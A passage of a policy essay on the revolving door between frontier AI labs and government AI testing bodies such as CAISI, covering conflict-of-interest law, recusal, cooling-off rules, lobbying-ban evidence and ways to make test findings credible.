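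Shares make the gap far bigger. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its current and former employees and consultants, and its officers and directors other than the founders, could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Those shares were worth about $27.8 billion at that Friday's closing price of $88.30. CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). If each evaluator cost $300,000 including overheads, CAISI's entire budget would pay for 33 of them, with almost nothing left for computers.

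US law forbids private employers, including AI labs, from topping up an official's pay for government work. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits, but not from AI companies, while the home institution keeps paying them. The Washington Examiner found from official documents that Georgetown University kept paying Benjamin Buchanan under the act while he worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, and that the government reimbursed the university every month.

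Lab employees who take a large pay cut to work in government oversight probably care more about the work than the money. But some can afford the cut only because they own valuable lab shares, which gives them a financial interest in the companies they oversee.

### What lab experience adds

The shortage of people who have trained a frontier model matters because a test shows only what the evaluators managed to get the model to do. If they give it clumsy tools and it fails to break into a server, they will report that it is bad at hacking, but a criminal with better tools may get it to break in. Someone who has built these systems has a better idea of how much extra training, better instructions or more computing time would improve the model's performance.

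Suppose a model can complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and the government treats anything above 50% as dangerous. Inexperienced evaluators get it to complete 35% and conclude that it is safe. Former lab researchers get it to complete 55% and conclude that it is dangerous. But if they interpret a few unclear results in the developer's favor, and this lowers the score by 10 points, they report 45%. That is closer to the true figure than the inexperienced evaluators' result, but it leads to the same wrong conclusion.

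A testing body without its own experts would have to rely on the labs' current employees to explain the results. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites an argument that agencies regulating new technologies seek guidance from industry experts partly because they lack expertise of their own. A former lab employee on a government salary has less of a conflict of interest than someone a lab still employs.

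Some people who leave labs are also unlikely to be lenient toward them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over the dangers of AI two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had "anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". A testing body that hired someone like him would have little reason to worry about leniency, but a person who left in protest might read an ambiguous result as a dangerous one.

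### What lab experience may distort

In an early study of regulatory capture in AI, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems governments work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy. Seven mentioned cultural capture through status, in which officials defer to people they admire. Staff moves were not among the six channels of industry influence the experts raised most often. Wei and colleagues also recommended that governments build their own technical expertise, which is hard to do without hiring from the labs.

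The interviews took place before most government testing, so they are better evidence of what experts feared than of what evaluators do. The closest evidence on conduct is still the SEC study of former Big Four accountants, who missed more errors at companies their old firms had audited.

An evaluator who used to work at a lab could bring assumptions that seem like common sense there. One is that a developer may release a model unless somebody finds a serious danger, whereas an outsider might expect the developer to prove that the model is safe. Labs also set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and an evaluator who helped write one may treat a result just below it as good news without asking whether the threshold was set correctly.

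A shared outlook can also make an official too strict with small companies. Dickinson argues that the best-organised firms tend to shape technology rules, which then protect them from competitors. An official from a lab with thousands of employees might consider a six-month testing programme normal, even though a ten-person startup might not survive it. The large labs would benefit even if the official never did them a favour. Dickinson prefers to rely mostly on general law, such as the law of fraud and negligence, and let courts apply it case by case. But courts usually act after someone has suffered the harm that testing before release is meant to prevent.

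The hope of returning to a lab could make evaluators search harder for problems but report them more gently. This incentive is probably stronger in AI than in most industries because of the pay gap between labs and government.

Lab experience seems much more useful for running tests than for deciding what to tell the public about them. Finding a hidden capability takes rare skills, but a good civil servant, doctor or engineer may also be able to judge whether ministers should hear about it. A testing body could therefore hire heavily from labs for the technical work without letting the same people control the final report.

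### Burns's four days

News reports differed on how Burns lost the job of CAISI director. The Washington Post, as excerpted by Slashdot, reported that the White House pushed him out over his Anthropic ties and that some senior figures there had not known in advance that he would be selected.

Mitchell, a correspondent for the conservative news site The Daily Signal, reported that the Commerce Department had picked Fall instead of Burns, who was still going through onboarding. A Commerce official thanked Burns for being willing to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. The site later changed its story, which had originally said that Burns would leave CAISI.

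These accounts are compatible on the timing, since a new employee can spend the first week onboarding, but they differ on who made the decision and why. The Post's version is more convincing. Its sources were anonymous, but it had several, and the Commerce Department gave no reason for dropping its own choice of director within days.

Officials reportedly objected to Burns because he came from Anthropic, a company the administration was fighting. His earlier job at OpenAI doesn't seem to have been a problem. Officials didn't say in either account that they feared he would be lenient with Anthropic. That would have been a reasonable concern, but there were ordinary ways to deal with it. Burns had already given up valuable Anthropic stock, according to Dean Ball, and could have stayed out of decisions about the company for a year.

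The episode probably also made recruitment harder. A lab researcher considering a government job now has to consider that they might give up shares and move to Washington, then lose the job the same week because of a dispute between their old employer and the president.

### CAISI after Burns

Fall had no known background at a frontier lab and had served in the first Trump administration, so neither objection to Burns applied to him. He resigned on 20 July after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson told Mitchell (*SCOOP*, 2026) that Raman would become acting director. Raman also runs NIST, so CAISI has had only a part-time acting director.

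In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time Burns left.

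CAISI had also stopped publishing its research by November, when the Associated Press described the centre's informal reporting to a White House office. Members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on the safety of AI systems had suddenly stopped, according to ABC News, which carried the story.

### Independence from labs and from politicians

A testing body needs to be independent of the labs so that it will report dangers a developer would prefer to hide, and of politicians so that it can publish findings that embarrass the government or a company it likes. A director straight from a lab may be willing to displease both labs and politicians, while one with no lab background may be completely dependent on the White House.

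CAISI's recent troubles have more to do with politicians than with former lab employees. Replacing Burns with Fall removed a tie to Anthropic. But CAISI has since lost its permanent director and stopped publishing reports, so outsiders can't check whether it is lenient towards the labs.

Political control can give the labs another way to influence testing. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute CAISI's findings in deference to the tech industry. A lab that can't persuade an evaluator to soften a report could complain to the White House instead, and a former White House adviser on its staff would know which officials to contact.

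Some people reasonably argue that moving CAISI closer to the president would give it more prominence and perhaps more money. An evaluator who finds a dangerous cyber capability needs someone with the power to act on it quickly, and NIST has little power. UK AISI sits inside a government department, and its chief technology officer advises the prime minister, so it is also close to politicians. Advising politicians becomes a problem for credibility when they can also decide which findings the public sees.

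One way to judge a testing body's independence is to look for findings that the politicians who oversee it would dislike. In September 2025, CAISI reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged American ones in performance and security. The finding may well be right, but it suited both the administration and the American labs, so it is poor evidence of independence from either.

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for Congress to make CAISI a permanent part of NIST by law, according to MeriTalk. This would make the office harder to abolish, but the White House could still choose or remove its director and hold back its reports. Congress would have to limit those powers separately, for example by giving the director a fixed term and setting a deadline for publishing test results.

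### What the law asks of someone who joins from a lab

The main US rule on officials' financial conflicts of interest is Section 208 of the federal criminal code, which also contains the Section 207(c) contact ban. Section 208 bars officials from taking part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. Taking part includes giving advice, so an evaluator who owns shares in a developer can't help draft the report on its model, even if somebody else signs it. The rule also applies once an official starts negotiating for a job with a company, but not when the official only hopes for one.

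An official with such an interest has three options:

- **Recusal.** The official stays out of the matter and somebody else does the work.
- **Divestment.** The official sells the shares. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate that postpones capital gains tax if the official puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds.
- **A waiver.** The person who appointed the official can allow them to take part if the interest is too small to be likely to affect their integrity. Members of the public can request a copy.

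The ethics office has exempted up to $15,000 of shares in the companies involved in a case, but only if the shares are publicly traded.

Under a separate regulation on impartiality, an official should not work on a case involving a lab they left within the past year if a reasonable person who knew the facts would doubt their fairness. The period is two years if the lab gave the person a special payment of more than $10,000 after learning about the government job. Letting a departing researcher keep unvested shares as a parting gift could trigger the longer period.

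The agency can authorise an official to take part despite the one-year rule. In deciding, it must consider, among other factors, how hard it would be to reassign the work. That will often be very hard at a body with a handful of qualified evaluators, so the exception is easiest to justify where conflicts of interest matter most.

Christiano's case shows why the law needs a rule about non-financial ties. Until he joined the government, he was a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes as a body of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. A trustee with no shares could still be reluctant to criticize a company they had helped to oversee. The impartiality rule would normally apply for a year, whereas a rule about shares would not cover the connection.

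Neither rule covers more distant ties, such as Buchanan's link to Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of his Georgetown research centre. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had complied with all ethics rules, but those rules don't treat a funder's investments as the official's own. Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict.

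### An evaluator with Anthropic shares

Suppose an evaluator leaves Anthropic on 1 June 2026 and joins CAISI the same day, owning 5,000 vested shares. The shares have no public market at that point, so the evaluator can sell them only if Anthropic arranges or permits a private sale. The exemption for small holdings doesn't cover private shares, so owning even one would bar the evaluator from assessing Anthropic's models unless the agency granted a waiver.

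The November listing gives the shares a public price, but the evaluator still can't sell them all. Companies that go public usually have lock-up agreements, which stop insiders from selling for a time. Anthropic's lock-up ends in stages. After the 315 million shares on the first day, MarketWatch lists these releases:

| Date | Shares released, up to |
|---|---|
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million |
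| 19 January 2027 | 353 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion |

More releases follow over the next year. The totals don't show how many shares any one person can sell, so assume that this evaluator can sell 1,000 on the first day and the rest by the end of March 2027.

After the first sale, the evaluator has 4,000 shares, worth $353,200 at $88.30 each. To get below the $15,000 limit at that price, they could keep no more than 169 shares. A certificate from the ethics office would let them postpone the tax but wouldn't release them from the lock-up. If the original 5,000 shares had cost them almost nothing, a 20% tax on the gain would be about $88,000.

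The evaluator's position changes as follows.

| Period | Rule on financial interests | One-year impartiality rule | Work on Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to November 2026 | Applies to any number of shares | Applies | Only with a waiver and an authorisation |
| From the listing until the shares are sold | Applies above $15,000 | Applies | Only with a waiver and an authorisation |
| April and May 2027, after selling everything | No longer applies | Applies | Only with an authorisation |
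| From June 2027 | No longer applies | No longer applies | Allowed |

When a share price moves quickly, a holding can cross the $15,000 limit even though the owner's loyalties presumably haven't changed. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed that Friday at $88.30, so a holding of 150 shares fell from $16,725, which is over the limit, to $13,245, which is under it.

The listing makes the conflict easier to end, because the evaluator can eventually sell at a fair price. Until then, the conflict is harder to ignore, because the evaluator can calculate losses they could only have guessed at before the listing. If a frank report about a dangerous capability cut Anthropic's share price by 5%, the evaluator's 4,000 remaining shares would lose $17,660 in value, more than a month's pay at the top of the federal scale. Testers may also learn about a dangerous model before other shareholders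 do, although the law forbids them to trade on that knowledge.

A simpler policy would be to require evaluators to sell all shares in AI developers as soon as they can. The Food and Drug Administration already bars many of its staff from owning shares in companies it regulates. This would be easy to explain to the public, but it would deter some recruits, and evaluators whose shares are under a lock-up would have to wait until it ended to sell.

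### Why recusal costs more when there are few labs

If tests are spread evenly across companies, an evaluator who has to avoid some of them loses this share of the work:

share of work lost = companies the evaluator must avoid ÷ companies the agency tests

A staff member who avoids a recent employer loses 0.025% of the work at an agency that oversees 4,000 companies, but 25% at a body that tests four labs. Researchers also move between labs, and someone who had recently worked at two of the four would lose half.

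The calculation may even be too optimistic for people who own shares. The ethics rules cover cases where a decision about one company can affect the finances of another, such as when someone reviews a new drug while owning shares in the maker of the only similar drug. Frontier labs compete for the same customers, so if a bad test result delays an OpenAI model, Anthropic may gain sales. An evaluator with a large holding in Anthropic might have to stay out of tests on OpenAI's models as well.

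Specialisation makes the shortage worse. Suppose CAISI has 30 technical staff but only three who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and two of them came from the same lab within the past year. If both recuse themselves when that lab submits a model, one person has to do the work of three, with no qualified colleague to check it.

A director is the hardest person to replace on a case, whereas a manager can give a lower-level employee's work to a colleague. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, whose Mythos model was one of the main national security concerns when he started. The one-year rule would probably have applied to him, so CAISI would have had to choose between keeping him out of one of its most urgent cases and letting him handle it under an official exemption, even though it involved his former employer.

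The one-year limit also fits AI badly. In the SEC study, examiners' bias lasted at least three years, but technical knowledge of a particular lab's models may be out of date within one. The rule therefore keeps evaluators away from their old lab while they know most about it, and lets them return while they may still be biased. A longer recusal would deal better with the bias and waste little useful knowledge after the first year, but would leave a small body short of staff for longer.

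### Making the findings easier to trust

Testing bodies can't avoid hiring from the labs, so they need ways to make their findings credible to people who don't trust the evaluators. The main proposals deal with different kinds of bias.

| Remedy | Loyalty to one lab | An outlook that all labs share | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test other labs' models only | Helps a lot | No help | No help |
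| Add people who never worked at a lab | Helps a little | Helps | No help |
| Publish methods and results | Helps | Helps | Helps if publication is compulsory |
| Let outsiders repeat the tests | Helps a lot | Depends on who they are | Helps if they can publish |

Mixed teams are the easiest remedy, but their make-up matters. The SEC's examiners also worked in teams, and having colleagues present did not cancel the bias. It would be better for former DeepMind researchers to test Anthropic's models and former Anthropic researchers to test DeepMind's. They would have the right skills without the personal tie, provided they had sold their shares.

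Former employees of different labs can still share assumptions common to all the labs. Biologists, military cyber specialists or aviation safety engineers might question those assumptions, but only if they have some authority. A newcomer who has never trained a model may defer to a colleague who has. Putting someone from outside the labs in charge of the final report would give outsiders' questions more weight, and the team could record any disagreements.

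Publishing methods lets outsiders see whether a test was thorough. ABC News points out that US car safety officials crash cars into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public. With that data, a buyer doesn't need to know where the engineers used to work. UK AISI has published part of its methods by releasing Inspect, the software it uses to run evaluations, for anyone to use.

AI evaluators can't publish everything, because a full list of questions about biological weapons could help someone build one, and a lab could train its next model to pass a test it had seen. But they can publish how many attempts the model got, which tools it had and how long they worked on it. They can also commit in advance to what will count as dangerous. In the earlier hacking example, evaluators who had publicly promised to raise the alarm at 50%, and to count unclear results in a fixed way, would find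 it much harder to report 45% instead of 55%.

Outside replication is the most convincing check because it doesn't require anyone to trust the original team. Suppose a testing body produces ten reports a year and an independent group repeats three of them, chosen at random. If that group would notice a softened finding 80% of the time, the chance of catching any particular one is

0.3 × 0.8 = 24%

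If evaluators softened four findings over several years, the chance of catching at least one would be

1 − 0.76⁴ ≈ 67%

Repeating randomly chosen tests would probably discourage habitual leniency, but it would usually miss a single favour done just before an evaluator leaves for a lab. It would be more useful for the oversight body to repeat every test led by someone who leaves for a lab within a year.

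The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2024. Each could catch the other's mistakes, and a politician in one country would find it hard to suppress what the other institute had found. But both institutes had recruited senior people from the same few labs, so their agreement does less to rule out bias from a shared outlook. A university or a national laboratory would be a better check on that bias.

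Outside groups can easily replicate a test when the developer has released its model for anyone to download, as DeepSeek has. For an unreleased model, they need the developer's permission. Even CAISI relies on developers to grant access voluntarily, so unless Congress requires them to give outside groups access, a lab that dislikes a result can refuse to let anyone repeat the test.

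## What cooling-off rules can and cannot achieve

Testing bodies both recruit from AI labs and lose staff to them. When someone leaves for a lab, the effect of a cooling-off rule depends on why the lab wants that person.

### Four kinds of rule

Contact bans and employment bans are the most common rules, but governments have others. Some, like the Pentagon's rule for departing generals, forbid both contact and private advice on lobbying. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, reports that Iowa, North Dakota and Maryland ban former officials from any paid "lobbying activity" during the cooling-off period. The Congressional Research Service lists a similar federal rule, a one-year restriction on helping anyone with certain trade and treaty negotiations. The last rule in the table is the lifetime ban on switching sides.

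| Rule | If the employer wants contacts | If it wants expertise | If the job is a reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact ban | Stops direct approaches to the old agency | No effect | No effect | Small, except for people who want to lobby |
| Ban on private advice too | Also stops advice on whom to approach and what to say | Blocks some knowledge of policy and procedure, but not technical work | Little effect | Hard to police |
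| Employment ban | Blocks all use of contacts until it ends | Blocks all use of expertise until it ends | Delays the reward | Lost pay, idle experts and fewer recruits |
| Lifetime ban on one's own cases | Stops approaches about those cases only | Little effect | Little effect | Small at first, but grows with every case an official handles |

A ban on private advice closes the biggest gap in a contact ban, but it is much harder to enforce. Agency staff can report a forbidden call from a former official, but when that official briefs a new colleague, the only witnesses work for the company that benefits.

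A temporary employment ban can't stop a lab from rewarding an official for past favours, but the delay makes the reward worth slightly less. At a discount rate of 10%, a $300,000 reward that arrives a year late is worth about $273,000 to the official. The delay may matter more by making the promise less reliable. The official has to trust for a year that the lab will honour an unwritten arrangement and that the executive who hinted at it will still work there.

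### A year costs more knowledge than access

Contacts and knowledge both lose value with time, but probably not at the same speed. Suppose a former official's access halves in value every year, as old colleagues change jobs, and technical knowledge of frontier AI halves every six months. Both half-lives are guesses. The share left after a given time is

share left = (1/2)^(time ÷ half-life)

After a one-year employment ban, 50% of the access is left but only 25% of the knowledge. If the government introduced the ban because it was worried about contacts, it has wasted 75% of the knowledge to halve the access. A one-year contact ban also halves access but leaves the knowledge usable throughout.

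The next table shows the share of a hire's value over a whole career that each rule removes. We count only the value of access to the old agency and assume the official does no relevant work during an employment ban.

| Rule | Access lost | Technical knowledge lost |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contact ban | 50% | None |
| Two-year contact ban | 75% | None |
| Six-month employment ban | 29% | 50% |
| One-year employment ban | 50% | 75% |
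| Two-year employment ban | 75% | 94% |

The second year of a contact ban removes only half as much access as the first. It would remove even less at CAISI, where directors have changed so quickly that former employees probably lose more than half of their connections to the director within a year.

Some evidence supports the idea that access fades as colleagues leave. Strickland (2023), in *The contingent value of connections*, studied former state legislators who became lobbyists, using records that span seven decades. They had about 2.6 more clients each than other lobbyists, but this advantage shrank by 0.04 to 0.09 clients for every extra percentage point of turnover in the legislature's membership between elections.

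The example makes employment bans look worse than they are in two respects. A researcher who spends the year at a university will keep up with much of the field, so less knowledge goes to waste. The public also benefits when some knowledge goes out of date, such as what a departing evaluator knows about the agency's next tests. If that knowledge loses half its value every three months, 25% of the value remains after a six-month employment ban and about 6% after a one-year ban. Under a contact ban, the lab can use all of it from the first day, unless the evaluator follows the separate confidentiality rules.

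### What happened when governments introduced bans

Bans seem to keep people out of lobbying for a while. By December 2025, forty US states had some restriction on what former officials could do. *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection* (Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues, 2026) compared legislators in states that had adopted such laws with those in states that adopted them later or never. Before the laws, 6.1% of departing legislators registered as lobbyists within a year and 9.4% within two years. The laws reduced these figures by 3.9 and 5.4 percentage points.

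The figures imply that registrations in the second year fell from 3.3% of departing legislators to 1.8%. They should have risen if the laws had merely made people wait a year. But some states' bans last two years, so the drop doesn't prove that anyone gave up lobbying for good.

By contrast, *The Declining Value of Revolving-Door Lobbyists* (Strickland, 2020) found that longer cooling-off periods had "slight or no substantive effects" on how many former legislators lobbied. Strickland later put the effect at roughly three fewer registered lobbyists in a state for each extra year of waiting. The two sets of results can be reconciled because Fisman and colleagues' figures cover the first two years after someone leaves, when a ban should matter most, while Strickland counted all former legislators registered as lobbyists, including those whose bans had ended long before. Bans also had no detectable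 effect on how many more clients former legislators had than competing lobbyists.

Congress's one-year contact ban for departing senior staff provides a more detailed test. The ban dates from 1991 but was rarely enforced until the Honest Leadership and Open Government Act of 2007. According to Wirsching's *Supporting Information for Sorting for K Street*, the act made Congress tell departing staff when their bans began and ended, and the two chambers now publish their names. The act also extended the ban on senior Senate staff to lobbying anyone in the Senate, while House staff still had to avoid only their former office or committee.

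*Congressional Staff and the Revolving Door* (Drutman and Cain, 2013) compares staff who earned at least 75% of a member's salary, whom the ban covered, with staff who earned 60 to 75%, whom it didn't. After 2007, the share who became lobbyists within a year of leaving fell more in the covered group. The drop was much larger in the Senate, where the ban was broader, and largest among Senate committee staff. Demand rose for Senate committee staff just below the salary threshold and for senior House committee staff, who were under a much narrower ban.

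This shift in demand suggests that firms were paying for access, but it also makes the ban's effect look bigger than it was. For example, if the share of covered staff who became lobbyists fell from 10% to 7%, and firms hired more uncovered staff instead, raising that group's share from 6% to 8%, the difference-in-differences estimate would be a fall of 5 percentage points, although the covered share fell by only 3. Some staff also moved below the threshold to escape the ban, which changed who was in each group. Much of the effect may also have been delay. The abstract of an earlier draft, which Election Law Blog reproduced, reports a measurable effect in the first year but "a much smaller effect on the probability of lobbying eventually".

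### Whether decisions improve

A cooling-off rule that reduces the number of lobbyists achieves little if officials make the same decisions as before. *What Do Revolving-Door Laws Do?* (Law and Long, 2012) examines whether such laws change those decisions. State utility commissioners set the prices that electricity companies may charge, and many later work in the private sector. If the hope of a job makes them favor the companies, a law that restricts such jobs should lower prices.

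Law and Long compared prices across states from 1960 to 1996, a period when states adopted these laws at different times. The only clear effect on what customers paid was a temporary fall in industrial prices, which were 5 to 9% lower in each of the first four years after a law began. The true effect may be smaller, because prices in the five years before adoption were already an estimated 3 to 4% below the baseline, though that difference was not statistically significant.

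Law and Long suggest that electricity companies have thin margins, so commissioners eventually had to let them pass on higher costs. The companies may also have found other ways to influence commissioners, such as campaign contributions. If so, a cooling-off rule for AI officials might bring a few years of tougher oversight before the labs put more money into lobbying.

Law and Long also traced 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Where the law forbade commissioners to work on their old cases after leaving, they served about three years less and were 40 percentage points less likely to take a private job. Both differences are very large, since the average commissioner served 6.6 years and only 36% of the group took private jobs. The sample is small and the comparison has few controls, so the true effects are probably more modest. One plausible reason for the shorter terms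 is that each additional year in office adds cases that the commissioner can never work on after leaving. A rule that looks mild therefore gives experienced people a reason to leave.

Two other studies are more encouraging. Fisman and colleagues cite work by Brancaccio and Kang on state rules that restrict later jobs for officials who issue municipal bonds. After states adopted the rules, governments issued simpler bonds, which suggests that the banks selling them had less influence over the design. Law and Long cite a study of companies with ties to cabinet members. The companies' shares did unusually well when Presidents Carter, Reagan and George H. W. Bush made the appointments, but less well under President Clinton, who had introduced tougher exit rules. Those rules may have led investors to expect less from the connections, although the four administrations also differed in many other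 ways.

### Ways round a ban

The salary threshold is the easiest part of a ban to escape. Some federal employees keep their pay just below it. Wirsching also found that congressional staff who moved from above the threshold to below it became about two percentage points more likely to leave for lobbying, a large increase given that only about 1.5% of staff leave for lobbying in an average year. Senior staff often set salaries in their own offices, so they may be able to stay below the threshold without their boss's help. One interviewee recalled a colleague who turned down a raise, saying "I don't want to get this extra lobbying ban".

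A rule based on duties would be harder to escape than one based on pay. An official can refuse a raise to stay under a pay threshold and keep the same job, but the only way to avoid a ban on officials who negotiate with labs is to stop negotiating with them.

Other former officials lobby without calling it lobbying. US law requires people to register as lobbyists only if they are paid, make more than one lobbying contact, and spend at least 20% of their time working for that client on lobbying. An executive who works 50 hours a week could therefore lobby for nearly ten of them without registering.

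d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2023), in *Shadow Lobbyists*, estimated how much such people are worth. They followed former members of Congress and senior staff who joined lobbying firms but didn't register. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10 to 20% when one of them arrived, about as much as when it hired an average registered lobbyist. Unregistered recruits who had never worked in Congress had no similar effect, so the firms weren't simply benefiting from an extra pair of hands. Tom Daschle, a former Senate majority leader, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser after leaving Congress. The firm's lobbying revenue went from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005, but Daschle didn't register as a lobbyist until 2016.

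A contact ban applies whether or not a former official registers as a lobbyist, but it still allows private advice, and clients may pay well for that alone. The public record doesn't show who is only advising and who is contacting officials. Lobbyists report their own working time, and no one verifies it. Congress's auditors check the reports that lobbyists file but don't have to look for people who should have filed and didn't. D'Este and colleagues found only one referral for illegal lobbying in the history of the 1995 disclosure law.

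Few of the best-known former officials at AI labs are mainly lobbyists, so they could easily keep lobbying under 20% of their time. It is probably better to look for violations at the agency. CAISI could require its staff to record every approach from a former colleague, and it could publish the list every quarter. This would cost very little.

Presidents have added tougher rules through ethics pledges, but a president can cancel them at any time. Trump signed an order in 2017 that extended the cooling-off periods for appointees, then cancelled it hours before leaving office in 2021.

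### People who decide not to apply

Exit rules also affect people who haven't joined the government yet. Fisman and colleagues found that states with these laws attracted 0.14 fewer new candidates per race, a fall of about 15% from an average of 0.92. Sitting legislators became more likely to run again, and more candidates stood unopposed. Moderates and independents dropped out in the greatest numbers. Fisman and colleagues suggest this is because people with strong ideologies want office for its own sake, while moderates care more about the career that follows.

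The same thing could happen at a testing body. If strict rules deterred researchers who see government as a two-year posting, more of the remaining applicants might have fixed views about AI, for or against the labs. The comparison is imperfect because evaluators don't run for election, and the evidence on quality is mixed. Fisman and colleagues found no clear change in candidates' education, and they cite an Italian study in which restrictions led to better-educated local politicians. But *Revolving door laws and state public utility commissioners* (Law and Long, 2011) found that commissioners in states with exit rules had less expertise.

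Fisman and colleagues' model gives a simple way to work out what a one-year ban costs a possible recruit:

cost of the ban = L − q

L is what the person would earn that year in the job the ban forbids, and q is what they could earn in the best job it allows. A one-year employment ban would cost $250,000 to a machine-learning researcher who could earn $400,000 at a lab or $150,000 at a university. That is $125,000 for each year of a two-year stint at CAISI, on top of the gap between government and lab pay. A contact ban would cost the researcher nothing, because training models doesn't involve contacting the Commerce Department.

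For a policy adviser the difference is smaller. If the adviser could earn $400,000 in a job that includes lobbying and $300,000 for private advice alone, a contact ban would cost the adviser $100,000. Employment bans are therefore most expensive for the people testing bodies find hardest to recruit, while contact bans mostly affect people whose contacts are of concern. A government could lower the cost of an employment ban by paying people while it lasts.

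### Different rules for different agencies

The main US exit law distinguishes between senior and junior officials in the executive branch but treats their agencies alike. Eckstein, Granov and Shillo argue in *Leave the Door Open?* that the law should vary with the agency people leave, the industry they oversaw, the firm they join and the job they do there. A Pentagon official who joins a defence contractor might face a longer ban than one who joins a supermarket chain. Bans could be shorter for agencies where expertise brings clear benefits.

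Their evidence comes from 6,430 directors and top executives of S&P 500 companies. In their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report that 495 of these people had worked in government. Of those, 83 came from the military and 65 from the Federal Reserve, while few or none came from the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Trade Commission. Over a third had moved within two years of leaving government, and 128 had joined a company in the sector where they had previously worked.

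These counts show that the revolving door differs between agencies, but they are a poor guide to where rules should be strict. The military is so large that it would supply many executives even if companies had no special interest in soldiers, and a single favour from a small agency could do more harm than many retired generals on company boards. The data also fit AI poorly, because OpenAI isn't in the index and an evaluator who moves to a lab is much more likely to get a research job than a board seat.

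Eckstein and colleagues also want agencies to keep records of where their former staff go, which would be useful whatever the merits of the rest of the proposal. CAISI could record each leaver's new employer and role, and the models that person had tested. After a few years, it would know whether its evaluators tend to join the labs they have just assessed.

### Case-by-case rules in Britain and the EU

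Britain already lets officials set different conditions for different jobs. Its Business Appointment Rules aim to do more than limit contact. According to the Scottish Government's *Employment after government business appointment rules*, they exist to prevent people from gaining an unfair advantage from the "knowledge and contacts" they acquired in government.

The rules cover ministers and civil servants at every level (Markson, 2025, *Revolving-doors shakeup*). Until October 2025, ministers and the most senior officials had to consult the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA). Its former chair, Eric Pickles, told MPs it was "next to useless". The government closed it on 13 October. Ministers now apply to the Independent Adviser on Ministerial Standards, according to the official notice *ACOBA's closure*. Gisela Stuart, who heads the Civil Service Commission, wrote in *Advising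 on exits* (2025) that the commission would advise on applications from senior civil servants and special advisers.

The change makes little difference for UK AISI because the commission handles only the top grades, and departments decide most other cases themselves. An AISI engineer who wants to join a lab needs approval from the department that relies on that lab for models to test. The department might approve the move too readily to stay on good terms with the lab, or be too strict because it doesn't want to lose the engineer.

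When Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025, Britain's appointments watchdog, ACOBA, told him not to lobby the British government for them, or advise them on bids for its contracts, until two years after he had left office. These conditions combined a contact ban with a limited ban on private advice, and let him take the jobs. But Sunak had left office as prime minister in July 2024, so only nine months of the two years remained.

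The EU can be stricter. Under its Staff Regulations, people who leave the European Commission, including its AI Office, must report any new job they take within two years. If the job relates to their work in their last three years there and could conflict with the Commission's legitimate interests, the Commission can attach conditions or forbid it. Senior officials also normally face a one-year ban on lobbying their former colleagues about matters they handled. The Commission could therefore stop an evaluator from joining a lab whose model they had just assessed, while letting a colleague who had never dealt with that lab join immediately.

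American law has no such flexibility for most AI officials. If Congress set up a new AI regulator within the Commerce Department, Section 207 would apply to it even if the new law didn't mention exit rules. The one-year contact ban would still not cover most evaluators because of its salary threshold. The ban would also be a weak safeguard against favours if the agency could block a model's release, because approval could be worth billions of dollars to a lab.

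### A test engineer, a negotiator and an agency head

A test engineer has valuable knowledge and few useful contacts, so a general employment ban would do more harm than good. The risks are that the engineer softens a report to please a future employer, or tells that employer how the tests work. Barring the engineer for about six months from joining any developer whose model they had tested in the past year would reduce both risks. The engineer could still join other labs immediately and tell them how the tests work, so evaluators would also need to change some tests whenever a colleague left. The government should pay the engineer's salary during the ban so that the rule doesn't deter recruits. At the top of the federal pay scale, six months would cost about $98,000, or 1% of CAISI's annual budget.

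For a policy negotiator, who might draft an executive order or agree testing terms with several labs, contacts and knowledge of what each side will accept matter much more. A contact ban alone would still let the negotiator help a lab prepare for the next round of talks. The trade and treaty rule is a better model because it forbids helping others as well as representing them. A similar rule for AI negotiators should last a year, cover only the policies the person worked on, and apply at any salary. The negotiator could still take a job at a lab and work on something else. However, the ban would often have little time left when the person joined a lab. When Dean Ball joined OpenAI in July 2026, more than half of any one-year ban from his White House job would already have passed.

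An agency head can do favours for every lab, has contacts across the government and knows what all the evaluators found. This is the only AI job for which a one-year ban on working for any frontier lab seems worth its drawbacks, since it would affect only one person at a time. A two-year contact ban should accompany it and cover both the Commerce Department and the White House offices that help direct CAISI's work. But the employment ban should last no longer than the person's time in the job. Otherwise, Collin Burns could have been barred from every frontier lab for a year after serving for four days.
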